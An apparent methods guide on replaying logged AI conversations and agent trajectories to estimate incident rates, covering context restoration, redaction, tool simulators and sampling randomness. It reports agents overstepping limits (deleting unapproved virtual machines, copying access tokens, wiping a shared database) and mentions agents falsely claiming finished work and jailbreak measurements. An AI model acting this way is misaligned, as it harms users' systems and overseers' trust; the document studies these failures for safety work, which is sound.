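The prefix should contain earlier turns exactly as the model saw them, which may differ from what the user saw. For example, the service may have left out the model's hidden reasoning from previous turns. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a related fault in its coding assistant, Claude Code. On March 26, Anthropic began clearing the model's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. This was meant to happen once per session, but a bug repeated it at every later turn, making Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. A replay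 that restored the full reasoning would have removed the fault, while one that stripped the reasoning from every session would have introduced it into sessions that never had it.

Sampling settings control how the service picks each fragment of text. The best known is temperature, which sets how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model nearly always gives its most likely answer, so a prompt that fails one time in ten will appear never to fail. Other product settings also affect answers. Anthropic lists a change to Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how much the model reasons before it answers, among the causes of users' complaints about the product in spring 2026. The serving configuration should contain all these values, but the developer has to check whether users could override them.

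A *feature flag* is a switch that turns part of a product on for some users and not others, often for a random few percent during a trial. *Routing* is the automatic choice of which model or group of servers handles a request. With either one, requests in the same exposure window can go to systems with different failure rates. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error that began on August 5, 2025 and sent about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a different context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). A load-balancing change on August 29 increased the number of affected requests. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ (2025).

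Suppose that in the invented incident, one group of servers handled 5 percent of turns, and the fault appeared only on those turns, at a rate of 240 per 100,000. The rate across all turns would still be 12 per 100,000. A replay on the other servers would produce no faults, and a replay only on the faulty group would overstate the overall rate by a factor of 20. The developer therefore needs the flags and route for each turn. If the log recorded neither, the developer can replay the prompts under each configuration and weight the results by each configuration's share of traffic, hour by hour if the shares changed.

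Filters also affect what users receive. An input filter can block or change a message before the model reads it, and an output filter can block an answer before the user sees it. Suppose the model produced 20 harmful answers per 100,000 turns and the live service's output filter caught 40 percent of them, so users received 12. A replay without the filter would give 20, which over 40 million turns means 8,000 harmful answers instead of 4,800. Replaying with today's filter would hide most of the incident if staff have since updated it to recognize the behavior. The developer should restore the old filter and report the rates before and after filtering.

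### Replaying the last turn or the whole conversation

A developer can replay the fifth answer in a conversation by keeping the four logged answers and regenerating only the fifth, or by starting from the first message and regenerating all five.

Some practitioners distrust any replay of a longer conversation. *Shadow Replay Punishes the Model That Would Have Changed the Conversation* (tianpan.co) describes a team that almost abandoned a new model after running a week of production traffic through it. The vendor's tests had ranked it clearly above the old model, but the model that judged the answers preferred it only 47 percent of the time. According to the essay, this happened because the users in the log were replying to the old model. If the new model asked a better clarifying question, the logged reply "yes, do option B" made no sense, and the judge counted the mismatch against the new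 model.

The essay objects to both ways of handling the old model's answers. Keeping them gives the new model a history it didn't write, while regenerating them leaves the user replying to answers that no longer exist. It concludes that such a replay is "a one-turn evaluation with extra noise". The essay describes one unnamed team and gives no data, but its argument is sound for judging a new model on an old model's conversations.

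Estimating how often an incident occurred is different because the developer replays the version that was live. The logged history is what the faulty version received as input, including its own earlier answers and any from a previous version. Regenerating only the next answer therefore recreates the original situation, and averaging over a representative sample of turns estimates how often the incident occurred in deployment without modeling how users behave.

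Regenerating the whole conversation gives up this advantage. Suppose the model's first answer is harmful in 1 percent of conversations. Every user who receives a harmful answer replies with something like "so I can skip tonight's dose?", and the model then gives harmful advice again half the time. Otherwise, it never gives harmful advice on the second turn. The field rate for second turns is therefore 0.5 percent, and replaying the second turn on the logged history gives the same rate, because 1 percent of the logged prefixes contain both the bad advice and the follow-up question.

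If the developer regenerates both answers, the new first answer will again be harmful in 1 percent of conversations, but mostly in different ones. If every opening message has the same failure probability, only 1 percent of the new harmful answers will be followed by a logged message that accepts the advice. The estimated second-turn rate will then be 0.005 percent, a hundredth of the true rate. If the failures are concentrated in opening messages that fail 24 percent of the time, the estimate will be about a quarter of the true rate.

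A simulated user can fix the mismatch by writing new replies to the new answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* as a way to extend their method to longer conversations, though they tested only single questions. The new replies are invented, however, and a simulator that is too trusting or too skeptical would distort the estimated rate. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. Their forecasts use conversations that an older model helped to write, so they had more to gain from regenerating the history than a developer replaying the faulty version would. The extra work is therefore probably seldom worthwhile in incident replay.

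The practitioners' criticism does apply when the developer runs another version, such as a proposed fix, on the faulty version's conversations. If the faulty version has already told the user to skip a dose, the replay will measure whether the proposed fix corrects or repeats that advice, but not whether it would have given the advice in the first place.

### Removing personal details edits the prompt

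Privacy rules may require the developer to strip names, addresses and other identifying details from prompts before replaying them. Williams and colleagues used software to remove account-linked identifiers and identifiable information from conversations before using them. In the medication incident, a user might have written that her mother Rosa, 84, has taken a blood thinner since her stroke on March 3. If the software replaces the name, age and date with placeholders, the replayed prompt no longer shows how old the patient is or how recent the stroke was. Both facts affect whether stopping the drug is dangerous. The placeholders also add text that was not in the original prompt.

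Angell and colleagues found that rewording a harmful request, while generally keeping its meaning, could change a model's probability of giving a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They had another model, Grok-3, rewrite each of 309 harmful requests from a standard test set 25 times without trying to trick the target, then estimated the probability of a harmful answer to every version. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, that probability was about one in a million for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, and one rewording raised it to 19 percent.

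That rewording was the most harmful of the 25, so it shows how far an edit can move the probability, not how far a typical edit does. The experiment also used small models that don't reason before answering, and requests that were already harmful. Applying the result to redaction is an inference, because replacing a name with a placeholder is a different kind of edit from rephrasing a sentence.

Redaction can greatly change how likely the model is to fail on a single prompt without changing the overall rate much, because increases on some prompts can cancel decreases on others across a large sample. The estimated rate will be biased if redaction tends to push in one direction, for instance by deleting the ages and diagnoses that would have made the model cautious. If a few prompts produce most of the failures, the estimate also depends heavily on how redaction affects those few.

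Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's production rates with the rates from replaying it on its own conversations. The live model answered users' original words, while the replayed model presumably answered redacted text. Their comparison can't separate any effect of redaction from the effects of other differences between the replay and the live service.

A developer could measure the effect of redaction directly by running the same prompts with and without it inside a secure system that releases only the counts. The risky group from the stratified sample is a better choice than reported failures, because the classifier selected it before anyone saw an answer. The developer should not use reported failures, because almost any edit to a prompt that has already failed will seem to make it safer. With 900 flags expected among the risky group's 100,000 replays, comparing the two runs could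 reveal a change of about 10 percent in the rate.

### A restoration test

The developer can see which parts of the context matter by adding them back one at a time and replaying the same prompts at each stage. Because the prompts stay the same, any change in the rate comes from the setup or from random sampling. In the invented incident, the developer might run 20,000 prompts from the risky group through five setups and get the following results.

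| Setup | Flagged answers in 20,000 |
|---|---|
| Weights, chat template and visible messages | 22 |
| Adding the system prompt of that day | 61 |
| Adding the original date | 66 |
| Adding user memory and custom instructions | 171 |
| Adding retrieved documents | 180 |

The system prompt and the user's stored details clearly matter here. The standard error of the difference between two stages is roughly the square root of their total number of flags, so the rise from 66 to 171 flags is nearly seven standard errors. The rise from 171 to 180 is only half a standard error, so the test hasn't shown any effect of the documents. A developer with limited time should focus on reproducing the system prompt and stored details exactly.

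Adding items in one order can mislead when the fault depends on a combination of them. If the fault needs both a line in the system prompt and a note in the user's memory, it will appear only once the later item is added, and the earlier one will seem not to matter. The developer should therefore also start from the complete setup and remove one item at a time, because removing either of the two would make the fault disappear. If either item can cause the fault alone, removing one will change little, but adding the items back in a different order will show that each matters.

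Tests can easily miss such effects, as Anthropic found with Claude Code. On April 16, 2026, the company added an instruction limiting the length of the model's messages. InfoQ (2026) reports that weeks of internal testing had found no regressions, but that broader ablations during the later investigation showed a 3 percent drop in quality for two models. Anthropic says the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. It also says that each of the three faults affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, and that neither staff use nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems. The prompts for a restoration test should therefore come from the users and dates that the fault affected.

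A rate that stops rising doesn't prove the setup is complete, because nobody can add back an item they don't know about. In the Grok case, a developer who restored everything except the appended lines would probably have seen a flat, low rate at every stage. Any surviving original answers provide a check. In the invented incident, 20,000 stored answers from the risky group should contain about 180 harmful ones, and a much lower count in the replay would mean something is missing. If the log recorded the length of each input, the developer can also compare it with the length of the rebuilt one. Eleven missing instructions would make the rebuilt input noticeably shorter.

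### Keeping a withdrawn version runnable

Repairing a system can destroy what a replay needs. xAI reported that it had deleted the appended instructions, removed the old code and refactored the whole system, and didn't mention keeping a working copy in its statement. The statement reproduces the instructions, but not reliably. In the third-party copy of the statement, one instruction begins "You tell like it is" in the full list and "You tell it like it is" in the list of those xAI blamed, so an investigator couldn't tell from this copy which wording the model had been given.

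Before making repairs, the developer should save the weights, serving code, settings, flags, routing rules and filters, and record when each was active. Anthropic serves its models on several kinds of hardware, so one version may need several saved configurations. Small numerical differences between servers can also affect the answers. Willison urged xAI to update its public prompt repository automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. The same practice would help with a private archive, since nobody would have to remember to update it.

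A developer with an archive of the parts must still assemble them correctly. Recording the final input just before it reaches the model, after all other code has added its text, is safer. To save space, the service can store each distinct block of standing instructions once and attach its identifier to every turn that used it. In the Grok case, such a record would have shown a new block of instructions appearing at about 11 PM on July 7.

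The developer should also run the replay through the live service's own code where possible. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main source of mismatch in their ChatGPT forecasts was a sampling pipeline that differed from the one used for production traffic. They say they have since fixed it.

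## Replaying conversations in which the model used tools

To replay a text-only answer, the developer needs only the restored input. But many models, called *agents*, use tools such as a command line, a web browser or a company's booking system, and read each result before choosing their next step. An agent's *trajectory* is the full sequence of reasoning, tool calls and results. To replay an agent's turn, the developer also needs something that responds to the tool calls as the tools would have responded at the time.

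### Why the original tools can't simply answer again

*Chronicle* (2026), which describes a system for turning agent failures into repeatable tests, gives several reasons why rerunning an agent rarely reproduces the original trajectory. The model's output varies between runs, the tools read outside data that has since changed, and retries affect how many times a step runs. In an example from tianpan.co's *The Trace Replay Your New Model Cannot Trust*, an agent creates an invoice and receives its number. If the same call runs a day later, it may create a duplicate invoice, fail because someone has removed the customer's record, or return a new number that doesn't match the rest of the conversation.

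The log can't supply every tool result, because a new run may make calls that the original never made. A coding agent that opened one settings file during the incident may open a different one in the replay, and the log won't contain that file.

Replaying a conversation with live tools can also repeat the harm. In the system card (safety report) for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes a user who allowed the model to delete three named remote virtual machines. The model couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking, stopped the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. An investigator who replayed that request a thousand times with working access could do the same damage to many more machines. Williams and colleagues raise the same problem for forecasting, because the leaks and damaging changes that a developer wants to predict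 could happen during the test.

Developers can limit this danger by isolating the test. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), after a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI required work on its cyber models to use isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, and sandboxed execution (running code where it can't affect other systems). These precautions make sense when replaying any agent incident, because the model is already known to misbehave.

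### Four ways to supply the results

The simplest way to supply tool results is to reuse the logged ones. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls this mock replay. The model reasons again but receives the tool outputs from the original run. These outputs are real and nothing outside the replay changes, but the method fails if the model makes a call that isn't in the log. Matching calls by their text can also return the wrong result, since a command that lists databases gives a shorter list after one is deleted. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) handles repeated steps by storing each one as a separate event and recording the order of events.

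Some replay systems repeat the original actions instead of letting the model choose again. *AgentReplay* (2026) does this by sending servers the recorded requests to measure their performance. *Chronicle*'s full replay makes no model calls, and it reproduced each of six recorded failures identically 20 times. Engineers need this for regression tests, which check that an old fault hasn't returned. This kind of replay can't estimate how often an incident occurs, because every run repeats the original outcome.

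A second source is a snapshot, a saved copy of files, programs and data from just before the turn. The developer restores it in a container, an isolated environment with its own file system, and runs the agent's commands there. Any command that needs only local files then returns a real result, even if the command isn't in the log. The developer could isolate the container as OpenAI does for its live coding product, Codex. According to the Codex system card, OpenAI runs the agent's commands in a container with no internet access while the agent is in control. A snapshot can't reproduce outside services, though, and many developers won't have saved one for each turn.

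A good snapshot can also contain working credentials. In another case from the GPT-5.6 system card, a job couldn't read its cloud files, so the model searched hidden folders for stored credentials and copied access tokens to another machine. The user had asked it to keep the job running but hadn't authorized either step. Before a replay, the developer should replace any credentials in the snapshot with inactive ones in the same format.

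A tool simulator, a language model that writes the results the tools would have returned, can respond to any call, but it sometimes makes up what a tool would do. *SynthTools* (2025) describes an audit in which each simulated tool received 8 to 10 difficult test calls, and the simulator answered 94 percent of the calls correctly. Among calls that should have succeeded, most errors came from tools whose descriptions didn't specify what should happen, so the simulator had to invent it. If errors were independent, a run of 20 calls would be error-free only 29 percent of the time, but the errors were concentrated in certain tools, with 57 percent of tools having none and about 10 percent having two or more. An incident that involves one of the error-prone tools could therefore replay inaccurately even if the simulator's average accuracy is high.

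Records of real tool calls help make simulated responses more accurate. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared tools simulated from documentation alone with tools simulated in code from observed behavior. The documentation-only versions returned generic error messages instead of the real server's specific codes, and by two measures of text similarity their responses were about a third as close to the real ones as the code versions' were. To make the comparison fair, the paper inferred from each real trace what data must have existed before the call and gave it to the simulator. An incident investigator can do the same. Otherwise, the simulator may treat a customer or file as nonexistent because its input didn't mention it.

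Simulators are least reliable where the log gives the least information about how the tools would respond. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes "hallucination drift", in which a simulator's responses depart from any real environment as the agent reaches states that the simulator wasn't trained on. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests simulators that receive the current state and the logic of each action, so its results may not carry over to environments with unwritten rules, and company systems tend to have many such rules.

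The remaining source of tool results is read-only access to the real services. This returns real data, but in its current state, which may include repairs and discussion of the incident. Read-only access can also leak private data, because a web request can carry it in its address. The service's own permissions should enforce read-only access, since the faulty version may ignore an instruction not to write.

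### OpenAI's experiment with internal coding agents

Williams and colleagues combined all four sources to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent inside OpenAI. They used roughly 120,000 trajectories that employees had generated in Codex with GPT-5.4. They sampled uniformly, but only from traffic for which OpenAI had the full state of the code, so the sample provides little evidence about trajectories whose files OpenAI couldn't recover.

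GPT-5.5 received each prefix and produced a new final turn. When it called a tool, GPT-5.4 acted as the simulator, with four aids:

- **The original trajectory.** The simulator could return the same result to an identical call and a plausible variation to a similar one. It could also reproduce the original run's temporary failures, which matters because, the researchers note, unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment.
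- **The code as it stood at the time.** The simulator had a container with the codebase at the relevant version, including files outside version control. It could run commands there and return the real output if they needed no network or outside data.
- **A database of past tool calls and responses.** These came from other conversations and showed what a given tool's output usually looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services and connectors.** The simulator could use these to work out what a network call would probably have returned.

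To test realism, the researchers asked a second copy of GPT-5.4 to judge which of two final turns was real. The judge saw the shared prefix followed by the real turn by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5's turn with simulated tools, in random order. The simulated turn won when the judge mistook it for the real one, so a win rate of 50 percent means the judge did no better than guessing. The researchers used agents to refine the prompts over eight rounds, alternately improving the simulator and strengthening the judge.

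The simulated turn won 11.6 percent of the time without the aids and 49.5 percent with all four. Every aid the team tested appeared to help on its own, and the gains appeared to add up. The result is slightly more impressive than the same result would be in a test of the simulator alone, because the two turns also came from different models and the judge could have used differences in their style.

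A win rate near 50 percent is less informative when the judge is weak, because a weaker judge recognizes fewer simulations from the same simulator. If the judge recognizes the simulation in a share q of the pairs and guesses in the rest, the simulated turn wins (1 − q)/2 of the time. On that assumption, q is about 77 percent without the aids and 1 percent with them. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports a later test with the same four aids and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, as the judge. The simulated trajectory won only 42 percent of the time, which implies that the judge recognized about 16 percent of the simulations. An earlier simulator with only two aids, the original trajectory and the code, came closer to 50 percent against a GPT-5.4 judge. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reports that the real trajectory won 52.5 percent of those comparisons. The traffic and the replayed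 model changed between these tests along with the judge, but the figures suggest that a developer should use the strongest judge it has.

### Whether a realistic trajectory gives the right rate

Even a perfect score on this test wouldn't show that the simulation produces misbehavior at the right rate, because the judge compares one pair at a time and the rate depends on how often rare events occur across thousands of runs.

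Suppose a tool fails in 2 percent of real turns but in only 1 percent of simulated ones, and every simulated turn looks plausible. An ideal judge that relied only on tool failures would pick as real the turn with a failure whenever only one turn in a pair had one. It would be right in 50.5 percent of all pairs, so the simulated turn would win 49.5 percent of the time. But if the agent misbehaves only after a tool failure, the replay would find half the real number of incidents. These failure rates are invented, and the match with OpenAI's figure proves nothing about its simulator, but a win rate of 49.5 percent is compatible with an error of this size.

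There is some reason to expect errors in that direction. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* discusses an agent that learned better from simulated office tools than from real ones, and takes this as a sign that simulated environments are more consistent and less noisy. An incident investigator needs that noise, since both GPT-5.6 cases above, the deleted machines and the copied tokens, began when the model failed to find or read something.

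A better test is to replay a model on its own trajectories and compare the rate of misbehavior with the rate in the original traffic. Williams and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4 on the internal Codex trajectories and found similar rates across the misalignment categories. In its summary, OpenAI describes the rates as matching "just about, within error bars". This is the most relevant published evidence for incident replay with tools, because an incident replay also runs a model on its own traffic. The match is encouraging, particularly because calculator hacking, where the ChatGPT forecasts were furthest off, also involved a tool.

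The comparison is weaker for rare, severe actions. OpenAI grades misaligned behavior from 0 to 4, with level 3 covering actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. In the GPT-5.5 system card, 0.01 percent of simulated trajectories reached level 3. At that rate, 120,000 trajectories would contain about 12 cases, and a simulator that doubled the rate would produce about 24. The difference of 12 would be only two standard errors, so a comparison of this size would miss the doubling about half the time.

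The simulator's access to the original trajectory may also have helped the rates match. If its responses steered the model toward repeating its original actions, the replay would partly copy the original outcomes. This would have little effect on an average over many turns, but it would matter if the developer ran each prompt 20 times to measure a rare behavior, because the runs would resemble one another and provide less information than 20 independent runs. OpenAI's published tests of the individual aids measured realism, not misbehavior rates. A developer could check for this effect by repeating the replay without giving the simulator the original trajectory.

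At least one forecast of a change between models has held up. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored internal use. More recently, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Both forecasts compare two models, so an error that affects both equally cancels out, but it would remain in an estimate of how many times one faulty version deleted something.

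### Example: an agent deletes a shared database

Suppose the developer in the invented incident also offered the faulty version as a coding agent. A user asked it to remove a temporary test database, but the command that lists databases timed out. The agent then found a database address in a local settings file and deleted that database, which a whole team shared. The log holds every command and its result. To estimate how often such deletions happened, the developer samples turns uniformly from the agent's log and replays each one from the user's message.

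For this turn, the developer should restore the code, the settings file and a copy of the databases from a backup made before the deletion, in a container with inactive credentials. The agent's account there needs the same permissions as the original. If the replay used today's database server, the shared database might be missing, or staff might have protected it from deletion, and the fault would seem to have disappeared.

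The hosting company's control service and the team's ticket system can't run in the container, so the developer simulates them. The simulator gets the logged results, past responses from the same services, and read-only access to the services where their data has changed little. It must reproduce the logged timeout. If the list command succeeds in the replay, the agent will probably find the test database and delete that one, as it should, and the estimated incident rate will be too low. Forcing a timeout in every sampled turn would make the estimate too high. Each turn should keep its own logged failures, so that they occur in the sample as often as they did in deployment. If the agent sends the service a different command at the moment of the timeout, that command should fail too, because the service was down.

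The investigator could save time by starting each run just before the deletion. *Chronicle*'s cut-point replay similarly runs new code at chosen steps and uses recorded results for the rest. Like replaying reported failures, starting runs this late can't show how often the incident occurs, but it helps to find the cause and test a fix.

### Why dropping divergent runs biases the rate

Some runs will make tool calls that the log doesn't contain, and any results supplied for those calls would be guesses. Dropping these runs to avoid guessing can leave most of the harm out of the estimate.

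Suppose the developer replays 100,000 agent turns, returns only logged results and drops every run that makes an unrecorded call. As in the earlier example, one turn in 2,000 is susceptible, and a susceptible turn ends in a deletion 24 percent of the time. The sample contains 50 susceptible turns, so about 12 ended in a deletion originally and about 12 will end in one in the replay. Only about 3 will end in one both times (50 × 0.24²). The log contains a result for the deletion command only if the original run issued it, so the other 9 deletions in the replay are unrecorded calls and the developer drops them. The developer also drops, say, 20,000 harmless runs that made unrecorded calls.

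| Treatment of runs that depart from the log | Deletions counted | Runs counted | Rate per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 3 | about 80,000 | 3.75 |
| Keep them and count them as harmless | 3 | 100,000 | 3 |
| Grade the first unrecorded call | 8 | 100,000 | 8 |
| Continue them in the container or with the simulator | 12 | 100,000 | 12 |

The third row is based on the assumption that in 5 of the 9 lost runs the deletion was the first unrecorded call. The developer can grade that command without executing it, so this improvement is safe and takes little work. In the other 4, the agent first made a different unrecorded call, such as listing the databases on another server, so the run must continue before the deletion appears. The fourth row gives the true rate only if the simulated results are faithful.

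If a share d of runs departs from the log, dropping them causes an error of d × (r_kept − r_dropped) in the estimated rate of harm, where r_kept and r_dropped are the rates among the kept and dropped runs. Here that is 0.2 × (3.75 − 45), or about −8 per 100,000. The error is negative because nearly all logged turns were harmless, so a run that turns harmful on replay usually has to do something the log doesn't contain. The error can be positive for other faults. For example, an agent that falsely claims to have finished its work may skip tool calls and never depart from the log, in which case dropping the divergent runs would overstate the rate.

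Phone agents provide some direct evidence of this bias. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) reports a test of five agents on the same 50 misuse tasks, both on a real phone and against logged trajectories. All five succeeded at least as often on the phone as in the logged version. A misuse task can usually be completed in several ways, but each logged trajectory contains only one, so strict matching rejects an agent that succeeds in another way. The researchers still consider the logged version a suitable substitute because it rarely overstated misuse. But for an incident estimate, understating harm is the more worrying error.

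A developer can legitimately drop a run when the reason existed before the model started, such as a missing backup or a container that failed to load. The developer should set the rules for dropping runs in advance and report how many turns were removed. As with other exclusions, the incident rate among those turns remains unknown.

The developer should also report separate rates for turns without tools, turns that ran entirely in a restored container and turns that needed the simulator. tianpan.co recommends a similar split and treats results that depend on lost state as closer to noise than signal. OpenAI's same-model comparison suggests that view is too pessimistic for coding work replayed with the full code state. For other kinds of work, the developer would have to run the comparison itself, using any incident turns whose original trajectories it still has.

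## Sampling randomness and how many times to run each prompt

A replay gives different answers from one run to the next, even with the prompts, context and tools restored, because the service picks the model's words partly at random. The developer has to work out which sampling settings to use, how many times to run each prompt, and what to conclude when a reported failure doesn't recur.

### Tokens and temperature

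The fragments of text that a language model produces are called *tokens*. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, and the service turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where T is the temperature. The service then draws the next token from these probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged, and a lower one favors the tokens that were already likely. Many services also discard unlikely tokens before the draw, for instance by keeping only the k likeliest, a setting known as *top-k*.

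Suppose the faulty version in the medication incident reaches a point where only two tokens are plausible. At a temperature of 1, the token leading to "ask your doctor" has a probability of 90 percent and the token leading to the harmful advice has 10 percent. The harmful token's probability falls to 1.2 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 25 percent at 2. If the live service ran at 1, a replay at 0.5 would therefore produce this failure about one-eighth as often. At 0, the service always takes the highest-scoring token, which researchers call *greedy* sampling, so the replay would never choose the harmful token.

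### Why answers differ at temperature zero

Greedy sampling involves no random draw, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. In practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰. The result is 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, whereas subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

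In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that this variation comes mainly from changes in server load. A service processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many requests are arriving. As tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) explains, the software splits its sums differently for small and large batches, so the rounding in one user's request depends on how many other people are using the service. According to the lab, this happens on ordinary processors and Google's TPU chips as well as on graphics chips. Engineers commonly blame the chips instead, because they do many additions in parallel and may finish them in a different order each time. In the passages that Willison (2025) quotes, the lab points out that the calculation behind each token usually contains no addition whose order depends on timing.

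The rounding differences are tiny and usually don't affect the answer. But when two tokens have almost the same score, the differences can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer can then change too. The lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers, which first diverged at around the 103rd token. It then rewrote the software to split its sums the same way regardless of batch size. *The Unseen Variable*, an article about the experiment, reports that all 1,000 answers were identical after this change.

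Making answers repeatable in this way slows the service. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the lab's method into SGLang, a program for serving models. They measured an average slowdown of 34 percent, compared with the 61.5 percent the lab had reported. SGLang also accepts a *seed* for each request, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, which makes an answer exactly repeatable even at a temperature above zero.

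A service that ran repeatable software and logged every seed could later regenerate the answers its users received and count the harmful ones, even if it had deleted the answers. But storing the answers would almost certainly cost less than slowing the whole service by a third to run that software, and without the software a logged seed doesn't guarantee the original answer. Each run of a prompt in the replay needs its own seed, because ten runs with the same seed on repeatable software would produce ten copies of one answer.

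There is no obvious reason why rounding differences would push the failure rate up or down, and at normal temperatures they are small compared with the randomness from sampling. A developer that replays at the live temperature can usually ignore them.

### Why a greedy replay gives the wrong rate

A replay at temperature zero gives nearly repeatable results, but it measures the share of prompts whose greedy answer is harmful, while the field rate depends on every prompt's failure probability. In the example where one prompt in 2,000 fails 24 percent of the time, the greedy answers to the susceptible prompts are probably harmless, so a greedy replay might find no failures. If those prompts failed 60 percent of the time, a greedy replay would probably show them all failing every time and overstate the rate.

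Angell and colleagues measured how much a single greedy answer can miss. They put 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small models trained to refuse them. They took one greedy answer to each request, then 10,000 at a temperature of 1, and had a grading model score each one for harmfulness.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
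|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the greedy test found about 5 requests that led to a harmful answer, while repeated sampling found about 232. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B also looked equally safe in the greedy test.

The right-hand column counts a request that fails once in 10,000 runs the same as one that fails every other time, so it is not a failure rate. It is also very sensitive to grading mistakes. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of the requests even if the model never misbehaved.

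*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. When the researchers sent unchanged requests many times and checked only for phrases of refusal, the attack appeared to succeed on 100 percent of the requests. The figure fell to 50 percent when a model judged the content of the answers, and to 42 percent in an informal manual review. The researchers leave open whether the extra successes come from a real weakness in the model or from incoherent answers that slip past the grader. Some of the increase that Angell and colleagues found may therefore be grading error. Even if most of it were, a greedy replay would still be wrong, because users of a live service usually don't get greedy answers.

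### What a failed reproduction proves

The natural first step after a complaint is to rerun the user's prompt. If the model fails on that prompt 24 percent of the time, the probability that ten runs show no failure is 0.76¹⁰, or 6.4 percent. About one such complaint in 16 will therefore look unfounded, even with a perfect replay setup.

If a prompt produces no failures in n runs, the developer can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure probabilities above 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For ten runs that limit is 26 percent, so ten runs without a failure don't rule out a failure rate of one in four. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, the developer needs 11 runs if the prompt fails 24 percent of the time and 299 if it fails 1 percent of the time. For small probabilities, the number of runs needed is about 3 divided by the probability.

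If a replay produces no failures, the prompt may fail only rarely, the setup may lack whatever triggered the fault, or the report may be wrong. Suppose the developer runs 100 reported prompts ten times each and gets no failures. If failures are concentrated in a few prompts, the setup is almost certainly missing something. If every prompt in the exposure window had the same tiny chance of failing, a perfect setup would give the same result. Replaying a large random sample can show whether the setup is sound, because a sound setup will produce about 12 failures per 100,000 turns whether failures are concentrated or evenly spread, while a setup without the trigger will produce few or none.

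Testers often run an agent only a few times on each task because each run is slow and expensive. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They reworded ordinary tasks until an agent did something harmful that the user hadn't asked for, such as wiping a project's files during a cleanup. To show that the rewording was responsible, they ran each original task five times and, for two of their agents, kept only the tasks that caused no harm in any run. A task that causes harm in 24 percent of runs would still pass this check about 25 percent of the time, so some of the original tasks may already have been risky.

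Jones and colleagues then took 117 reworded instructions that had caused harm with Claude 4.5 Haiku or Claude 4.5 Opus and ran each one three times on seven other agents. Depending on the agent, between 35.0 and 53.8 percent of the instructions caused harm in at least one of the three runs. The chance of harm in a single run can't be calculated from these published shares alone. For the agent with 35.0 percent, it would be about 13 percent if all the instructions were equally risky, and 35 percent if each instruction either always or never caused harm. For the agent with 53.8 percent, it would be between 23 and 54 percent. A developer that reported the share of instructions that failed at least once in three runs as an incident rate could overstate the rate by a factor of nearly three.

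### Anthropic's intermittent faults in 2025

Failures in the serving software can be even harder to reproduce than failures in the model. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that three infrastructure bugs had intermittently degraded Claude's answers between August and early September. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problem at first looked like normal variation in performance.

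One of the bugs, a routing error, at first sent about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. If the service had chosen a route afresh for each request, an engineer who sent a user's prompt ten times would have missed those servers 92 percent of the time. Even in the worst hour, when 16 percent of requests went to the wrong servers, the engineer would have missed them 17 percent of the time. Ten normal answers would therefore have proved little, even if the wrong servers had spoiled every answer they gave. If a service keeps sending each user to the same servers, one user may see a fault in every answer while the engineer never sees it.

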